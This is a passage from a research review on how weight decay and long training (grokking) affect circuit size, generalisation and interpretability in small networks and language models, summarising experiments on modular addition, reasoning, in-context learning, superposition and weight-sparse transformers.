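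Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, asked how widely a network spreads a rule over its neurons. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, and measured the first layer with an effective count:

N = (Σ a)² / Σ a²

Here a is the norm of a neuron's outgoing weights. Four neurons with equal norms have an effective count of 4. If the norms are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the count is 16/10, or 1.6.

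Ordinary training with Adam gave an effective count of about 154. About 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average. Sager and colleagues then made a single change, rescaling the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights at each step so that every neuron's gradient had the same length but kept its direction. This raised the effective count to 254. Training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

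Both networks seem to have used the rotation algorithm, though the evidence is less direct than for Nanda's transformer. The formula with cosines of a + b − c explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the ordinary network's logits and 42 per cent in the other's. But the fitted formula on its own gave the right answer to every held-out sum, and two tests for the Pizza algorithm were negative.

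The ordinary circuit became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay before the network generalised. Nearly all of the neurons took part when the network had just fitted its training data, at around epoch 100. By the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, the effective number of neurons was between about 150 and 170, and it changed little afterwards. This seems to support the view that late generalisation makes small networks easier to interpret, since the circuit shrank as the network came to rely on the general rule.

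Other runs show that late generalisation and concentration don't depend on each other. The networks with equalised gradients also grokked, but their circuits didn't concentrate. When Sager and colleagues equalised the gradients of a network that had already generalised, its circuit spread to over 95 per cent of the layer within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. On sparse parity, ordinary training produced an effective count of only 15 per cent of the layer, although the network generalised without delay.

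The concentration comes from how weight decay enters the update. Sager and colleagues used Adam with an L2 penalty (coupled decay), which acts most strongly on weights with small gradients. For a weight of 0.1 with λ = 0.001 and a gradient of 0.00001, the decay term λw is 0.0001, ten times larger than the gradient. Adam still takes a step of roughly its normal size, about 0.001 here, and nearly all of that step shrinks the weight, which could reach zero in about a hundred steps. The weights of a neuron with weak gradients therefore shrink towards zero, and its gradients become weaker as its outgoing weights shrink.

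Sager and colleagues checked this by changing the gradient and the decay separately for each neuron. The last column gives the effective count as a share of the layer.

| Gradient | Decay | Share of layer in use |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 61% |
| equalised | ordinary | 99% |
| ordinary | adjusted to each neuron's gradient | 99% |
| equalised | scaled by the same factor | 57% |

Equalising the gradients made no difference if the weight decay changed in proportion, because whether a neuron survives depends on the ratio of gradient to decay.

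AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient rescaling, so it doesn't usually have this effect. The same MLP trained with AdamW used 91 per cent of its layer. A transformer of Nanda's design, with P = 113 and a weight decay of 1, used 96 per cent. The best-known example of a readable grokked network therefore spreads its rule over almost all of its MLP neurons. It is readable because many neurons share a small number of frequencies.

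Circuit size also depends on how it is measured. Sager and colleagues pruned their networks by repeatedly removing the neuron whose removal raised the training loss least. To keep 95 per cent test accuracy, the MLP trained with AdamW needed about 77 neurons and the one trained with Adam and an L2 penalty about 70, although their effective neuron counts differed widely. The network with equalised gradients needed 155. In a wider layer of 2,048 neurons, the pruned circuit ranged from 14 to 22 neurons with one training method and from 138 to 229 with another. Sager and colleagues conclude that circuit size reflects the training method as well as the task. A small circuit is therefore weak evidence that a network has found a simple rule.

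Individual neurons were also clearer in the networks with equalised gradients. In a typical neuron, the strongest frequency accounted for 88 per cent of the power in the incoming weights, against 67 per cent in the ordinary network. But the layer as a whole relied on more frequencies. It needed its 12 strongest input frequencies to reach 96 per cent accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 97 per cent with 8. An analyst who studies neurons one at a time would therefore do better with equalised gradients, but one who wants the shortest list of neurons or frequencies would choose the ordinary network.

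The choice also has practical consequences.

| | Concentrated circuit | Spread-out circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removable, least used first, with test accuracy still at 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Most harmful deletions needed to push accuracy below 50% | 23 neurons | 61 neurons |
| Epochs to learn subtraction (1,410 from scratch) | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication (1,200 from scratch) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

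A concentrated circuit is easier to prune because many of its neurons do nothing. These idle neurons also help the network learn subtraction after addition, since subtraction uses the same frequencies in new combinations. When Sager and colleagues deleted them before switching from addition to subtraction, learning subtraction took about 1,200 epochs instead of 650. Multiplication doesn't use those frequencies, and both networks learned it more slowly after training on addition. A spread-out circuit is more robust to damage because no small group of neurons is indispensable.

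### Changing the weight decay itself

Direct evidence on weight decay comes partly from networks whose weights are unusually easy to read. A bilinear layer has no ReLU and instead multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In an image classifier with one such layer, the score for each digit is exactly

score = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

where x is the image after a linear embedding. Each vᵢ is a pattern that can be displayed as a picture, and λᵢ (an eigenvalue, not the strength of decay) says how much that pattern counts for or against the digit. Anyone can calculate both from the weights without running the network on any data.

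In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an early workshop report, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) compared pictures of the features learned by classifiers of handwritten digits. Without regularisation, the features were speckled and had large values near the edges of the image, where there is rarely any ink. Adding random noise to each layer's inputs during training removed the values at the edges and raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. Weight decay reduced the fine speckle but, when used alone, lowered accuracy. Pearce and colleagues conclude that both methods make the features more interpretable.

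The full paper, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), gives weight decay a smaller role. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained classifiers with different amounts of decay and of noise in the input images. They used (Σ|λ|)²/Σλ² to count the patterns that matter, a formula Sager and colleagues later used for neurons. Decay removed the long tail of minor patterns but barely changed the main ones, while noise made the main ones cleaner.

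The two accounts may differ because the workshop report relied on looking at a few pictures, whereas the later paper also measured how sparse the patterns were. The experiments differed too, with noise added at every layer in one and only to the images in the other.

According to the later paper, removing the tail greatly reduces the work of analysing a network completely. This claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is the closest these studies come to evidence about human effort. The reduction may also be possible without weight decay. In the workshop report, keeping only ten patterns per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an analyst who can accept a small error could ignore the rest. Neither paper was designed to study late generalisation, so the results concern only weight decay.

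Xu took a bracket-counting transformer that had already grokked and continued training it with four strengths of weight decay.

| Weight decay after generalisation | Test accuracy | Variance in depth explained by a linear probe | Parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 98.7% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 89.8% | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 85.1% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 70.9% | 14.3 |

Removing the decay lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and let a linear probe read the depth almost perfectly. Doubling the decay made the depth harder for the linear probe to read. The more flexible probe recovered about 99 per cent at every setting, so decay had changed the form of the information without destroying it. In this experiment, weight decay was needed to reach the general rule, but afterwards it made one part of the network harder to read.

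The attention patterns changed in the other direction. Xu used entropy to measure how evenly attention was spread. Perfectly even attention over strings of 24 brackets would have an average entropy of 2.28. The measured value was 2.27 with the decay unchanged and 2.15 without it, so the simple averaging pattern had become a little less clear. Linear probes and attention patterns again differ on which network is easier to interpret.

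Xu suggests training with strong decay until a network generalises, then reducing the decay to make the representations more readable. This would take little effort to try on other tasks. The evidence so far comes from one small task in which the right quantity to probe for was obvious, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it in that form.

In the same paper, ablation identifies an essential part of a network without explaining it. In a second task, a larger transformer translated commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Xu found the main directions in which its attention weights had recently been moving. When the network generalised, weight decay accounted for 99.8 per cent of the movement along the first direction. Deleting the top two directions from the weights lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points, while deleting random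 directions had no effect. Yet small movements along the main direction changed the output very little and had almost no recognisable connection with the task. Passing an ablation test is therefore more informative when the test is of an existing explanation.

### The missing comparison

Whether weight decay makes a transformer easier to interpret is still open, because none of these experiments compared transformers that generalise equally well but were trained throughout with different amounts of decay. Manning-Coe and colleagues kept the decay fixed. Sager and colleagues studied MLPs, and mostly changed how the decay acted on individual neurons. Xu changed it only after the network had generalised, and the networks trained without decay from the start never generalised, so they can serve only as examples of memorisation.

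The experiment looks feasible because networks can generalise without weight decay if they use squared error or StableMax, and small starting weights can remove the delay when decay is present. A team could train four groups of networks, with and without decay and with and without a delay, and keep only those that reach the same test loss. All four groups would need the same loss function, since it may also affect internal structure. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) already matches language models in this way, comparing circuit sizes at similar loss.

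The team could then apply pruning, Fourier analysis and ablation to every group with the same settings. To measure human effort, they would give the weights to analysts who don't know how each network was trained, and record how long the analysts take and whether their explanations predict the network's mistakes. At least one task should have a solution the analysts don't know beforehand, because on modular addition they would all start with a Fourier transform and the sceptics' objection would remain.

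## Language tasks, larger models and networks trained to be sparse

Language is less regular than modular addition, so late generalisation on language tasks is better evidence that long training can help outside arithmetic. The first studies still used small transformers and artificial data, which let researchers control exactly what each network had seen.

### Sentence structure

English speakers turn "The dog that has barked is hungry" into a question by moving "is", the verb of the main clause, to the front. A cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Has the dog that barked is hungry?" Both rules give the same question for "The dog is hungry". In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 100,000 examples that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where only the first rule gives the correct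 question. A second task, on verb tense, had the same design.

Training loss was flat from about step 10,000, and accuracy on new sentences of the familiar kind also levelled off early. At that point, the networks averaged below 40 per cent on the harder questions and below 50 per cent on the harder tense examples. By step 300,000 the averages had risen to around 80 per cent, and several networks were almost perfect. Earlier studies stopped training too soon, which is partly why they concluded that ordinary transformers fail at such tasks. At eight examples per step, 300,000 steps cover the training set about 24 times, far fewer than in the modular addition runs.

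This delay differs from the one in arithmetic because the networks had done more than memorise. They could already handle new sentences like those in training, and later switched from one general rule to another. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) treats the two effects as distinct and emphasises the training data more than the architecture.

Murty and colleagues did not compare different strengths of weight decay. The weights grew in all their networks, and the size of the weights did not distinguish the networks that learned the structural rule from those that didn't. Whether a network learned the rule depended more on its depth. Most networks of the best intermediate depth learned it, while the shallowest and deepest seldom or never did. Networks of the best depth also came closest to computing in a tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into sentences. But the networks that failed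 to learn the rule had trees close to the correct grammar too, so a recognisable structure again did not guarantee generalisation.

### Chaining two facts

A network that has learned who performed "Imagine" and who that performer married should be able to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this skill in an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training set contained all 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step combinations. Five per cent of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a combination.

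An eight-layer transformer fitted this data in about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of the other 95 per cent of facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent, but it became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. On combinations of the facts seen only individually, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

The improvement came earlier with stronger weight decay. The main runs used a learning rate (η) of 0.0001 and a weight decay (λ) of 0.1. If the learning rate stayed constant after warm-up, ηλ multiplied by the roughly 700,000 steps is about 7, close to the values of 8 to 13 in Xu's arithmetic runs.

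Wang and colleagues explain the delay in generalisation by circuit efficiency. A lookup table has to store each individual fact and each combination of facts in the training set, about 314,000 items in total. A circuit that looks up one fact and then the other stores each individual fact at most twice, for a maximum of 80,000 items. Adding combinations widens this gap, and networks trained with more combinations per fact generalised sooner. At 18 combinations per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting its training data.

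Adding entities while keeping that ratio fixed made no such difference, so the team argued that the make-up of the data matters more than its size. This is evidence against a single critical dataset size, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind that idea, because extra entities, unlike extra sums in modular addition, add facts that the general solution must also store.

To find out why the other combinations failed, the team replaced internal states with states from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. The lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers the second. A fact can therefore serve as the second step only if the upper layers hold a copy of it, and training did not push the network to store copies there of facts it never used in that step. On a different task, such as deciding which of two entities is older, the network looked up both facts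 in the same layers. On that task it generalised even to facts it had seen only on their own, again late in training.

This diagnosis suggests using the same weights for both steps. Wang and colleagues had some success late in training when they made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) took this further with a network that can apply the same four-layer block several times. With one pass through the block, the network never solved combinations of unfamiliar facts. It solved them after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and after about 2,000 with four. The network with four passes first memorised, then generalised to combinations of familiar facts, and only then to combinations of unfamiliar ones. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which uses as much computation as two passes, failed on the unfamiliar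 facts.

Sharing weights may not be enough. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a similar looped network that fitted its training data perfectly but still made mistakes on unfamiliar combinations. The network had found the linking entity before its second pass and could recall each individual fact within one pass, so where the facts were stored can't explain the remaining errors.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether the delay matters. In its weight-sharing transformers, networks that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path on familiar data as those that had. Some networks grokked without using the general circuit, and others had the circuit but did not grok. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw the second step form during the delay. The difference in architecture may explain these conflicting results, but they still make late generalisation on a reasoning task weak evidence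 about how a network reasons.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that this ability can disappear with long training. Each input to their 12-layer transformer contained eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and a ninth for the network to label. At least one of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the input or recall it from its weights.

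Singh and colleagues tested whether the network was copying labels or recalling stored ones by giving it inputs with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so that only copying would work. Without regularisation, accuracy on these inputs rose and then slowly fell over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss kept improving. An L2 penalty prevented the decline for as long as they trained the network. They infer that copying needs smaller weights than storing 32,000 labelled pictures, the kind of difference that circuit efficiency depends on.

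In-context learning declined again when the weight decay penalty exceeded 0.0001, and networks that kept in-context learning recalled few or no labels from their weights. Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the decline, but decay on the MLP layers or the picture encoder reduced it. Other research finds that MLP layers store much of a network's information, so decay there probably increases the penalty on recall.

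The theoretical analysis in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) is less favourable to weight decay. In its minimal model, in-context learning persists without regularisation because the attention weight behind it keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Penalising that weight can make the ability fade, because once the network has memorised enough, too little loss remains to keep the weight from shrinking. The model's predictions without a penalty differ from the experimental results, but both suggest that the effect of decay depends on which layers it shrinks.

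Later experiments found that in-context learning fades partly because of the training data. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer transformer without MLPs. After in-context learning faded, the network still copied a label from the input, but it used its weights to decide which label to copy and ignored the picture paired with it. The second layer hardly changed during this switch, while the first layer took on a different role. In-context learning persisted when the researchers made the example in the input identical to the picture being classified, so regularisation isn't the only way to preserve it.

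*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the fading as a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. It covers one-layer networks that never form the usual two-layer copying circuit, so the details of that circuit can't fully explain the fading. These experiments used small transformers, and their findings about decay may not apply to language models.

### Text that a model sees about once

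Some researchers doubt that grokking has much to do with large language models, because these models usually see most of their training text about once. In arithmetic tasks, a network gets a low training loss by memorising examples that it will see again. If every batch is new, the training loss measures performance on text the network has not yet trained on, and memorising earlier text does little to lower it. It is then not obvious how the network could fit its training data before it generalises.

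Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) still report such gaps in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from a training run of close to one pass through its data. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed near its final value. Texts reached this point at different times, and scores on related benchmark questions improved later. Scores in mathematics and code improved only after the model had memorised many more texts than it needed for gains on common-sense questions.

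OLMoE sends each input through only some of its parts, called experts. After the loss on a text had settled, the routes that different texts took through the experts kept becoming more alike. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was learning structure it could reuse across texts.

However, their definition of memorising is much looser than the one used in work on arithmetic. They acknowledge that the loss on a text can become low before the model has seen it, which most people would call generalisation. They also focused on benchmark questions that the model eventually answered consistently, and fine-tuned each saved version before testing it. The results show that benchmark skills can improve after the loss on related text has settled, but not that the model replaced a lookup table with a rule.

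Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear what pretraining contributed, and that the OLMoE study had no held-out set. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase containing the error and the words needed to spot it, and checked whether that phrase appeared in the training text.

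The models reached 80 per cent accuracy sooner on pairs whose phrases did appear. To check whether this was chance, the team randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. For five of the six types of grammar that qualified for the test, the real delay was longer than chance would explain in at least two of three training runs.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorising, because phrases that appear in the text tend to contain more common words, which may be easier anyway. Random groups don't control for this. A phrase also counted as seen if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if only after accuracy had risen. The internal changes were also mixed. Attention to the relevant earlier word became concentrated in a few heads, but the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences spread over more independent directions. Neither pretraining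 study varied weight decay.

Training on a single pass through the data may become less common. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3 per cent while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. They therefore trained models with repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes or parameters raised the held-out loss. The best decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion, and with such settings the loss kept falling as models grew larger.

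Two later studies agree that training on repeated data requires more regularisation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 reduced the measured tendency to overfit by about 70 per cent. The higher decay also raised the loss after a single pass through the data, so strong decay helps only when data is scarce relative to computing power. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of the input improves results further when combined with strong decay.

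These results make weight decay relevant to language models that reuse their data, but they aren't evidence of grokking. The best runs made 8 or 16 passes over the data, and extra passes under ordinary decay made performance worse. It is not known whether performance would recover after thousands of passes.

### Overlapping features and lower loss

Even if weight decay helps generalisation, it may not make language models both better and easier to interpret, because work on superposition suggests that these two aims can conflict. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a small network that compresses n features into m numbers, much like the one Henighan and colleagues studied. Some features occur far more often than others.

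Weight decay controlled how many features the network kept. With strong decay, the network gave the most common features separate directions and dropped the rest, which is weak superposition. With little or no decay, it kept many more features and let them overlap. To get the strongest superposition, the team replaced decay with its reverse, a rule that pushes the weights for every feature towards a length of 1. The best-known results for strong superposition therefore come from this rule rather than from light decay.

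When features don't overlap, the loss comes from those that the network ignores:

loss ≈ (4/3) × (sum of the frequencies of the ignored features)

Suppose 1,000 features have frequencies that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, scaled so that one feature is active on average. A network of width 50 that represents only the 50 most frequent features has a loss of about 0.53, and one of width 100 that represents the top 100 has a loss of about 0.41, so doubling the width removes less than a quarter of the loss. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between features. The squared size of these overlaps is about 1/m for a network of width m, so doubling the width halves the loss. At equal width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. Four families of open language models also showed strong superposition, and their loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

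A direction that stands for one feature is easier to interpret than one that contributes to dozens, but a network that keeps its features separate has room for fewer of them. Strong weight decay would then make a model easier to interpret partly by preventing it from representing rare features.

The toy model leaves out much that could change the trade-off. It has no attention or other transformer layers and doesn't predict text. Its features are independent of one another, and the team measured overlap without testing whether anyone could interpret the networks. It also trains on new data at every step, so it can't memorise, and weight decay can't improve its generalisation. The decay values don't transfer directly to language models, which show strong superposition even though 0.1 is a standard setting for training them. The same value gave weak superposition in the toy model.

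Independence matters because real features tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other.

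Weight decay favours keeping only the strongest patterns of words occurring together, because this needs smaller weights. If the network keeps the m strongest patterns, where m is the number of hidden numbers, the squared norm of its weights is m. If it instead gives each of d words a direction of length 1 and uses the ReLU to filter out the interference, the squared norm is about d. With 1,000 hidden numbers and 10,000 words, the squared norm is 1,000 for the first solution and about 10,000 for the second. The first solution works well only if a few shared patterns explain most of the data.

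In the trained networks, words with related meanings formed clusters when the hidden layer was small. The clusters weakened when the layer had 800 units but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Weight decay can therefore organise the overlap between word representations as well as reduce it. Organised overlap makes the overall layout easier to recognise, since related words lie together and the months form a circle, but it makes individual words harder to separate.

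### Forcing weights to zero

A more direct approach is to limit the number of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models that a team at OpenAI trained on Python code. After every AdamW step, the team set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The team gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. The optimiser still calculated updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if its weight became large enough.

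Unlike this method, weight decay sets no limit on how many weights remain. If decay halves weights of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, all three connections remain, whereas a rule that keeps only the largest leaves 0.5, 0 and 0. Decay can also favour more connections. In the earlier model whose two weights had to add up to 1, it led to 0.5 and 0.5, because their squares sum to 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a square of 1. A limit of one connection would have forced one weight to be 1 and the other 0.

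To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit's components badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

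The team worked out three circuits by hand, each taking about one working day of a researcher's time. This is one of the field's few figures for human effort, but the team chose circuits that looked simple and did not record a comparable time for dense models. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

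Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, much as Xu's bracket-counting transformer did. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the team predicted that long lists would make the model close a nested list wrongly. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake is stronger evidence that the team understands the circuit than finding a small circuit alone.

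For a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer connections shrank the circuits but raised the pretraining loss. Making the model wider with the same number of connections improved both. But wider matrices take more computing power, and the optimiser has to process the zeroed entries too. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million working connections has 10 billion entries. The team calls sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, doubts that they will ever match the most capable models, and has not yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of connections.

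They are therefore also trying to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate each model's internal states into the other's. Training rewards the pair for giving the right output even when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The results are preliminary.

### Explaining weights one at a time

A small circuit for a chosen task may do other things on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights across a model's ordinary range of text. They deleted one MLP weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing when each weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking".

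To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then restored it only where the rule didn't apply. The rule had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25 per cent in the second. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text. The strict test repeated this on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average.

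| Model | Nonzero weights explained, one new sample | Nonzero weights explained, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training data. Under the strict test, the share of explained weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of this advantage arises because dense models spread a computation over many weights, so deleting one changes little and leaves little to explain. Even in the best sparse model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the test. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't describe what the weight computes.
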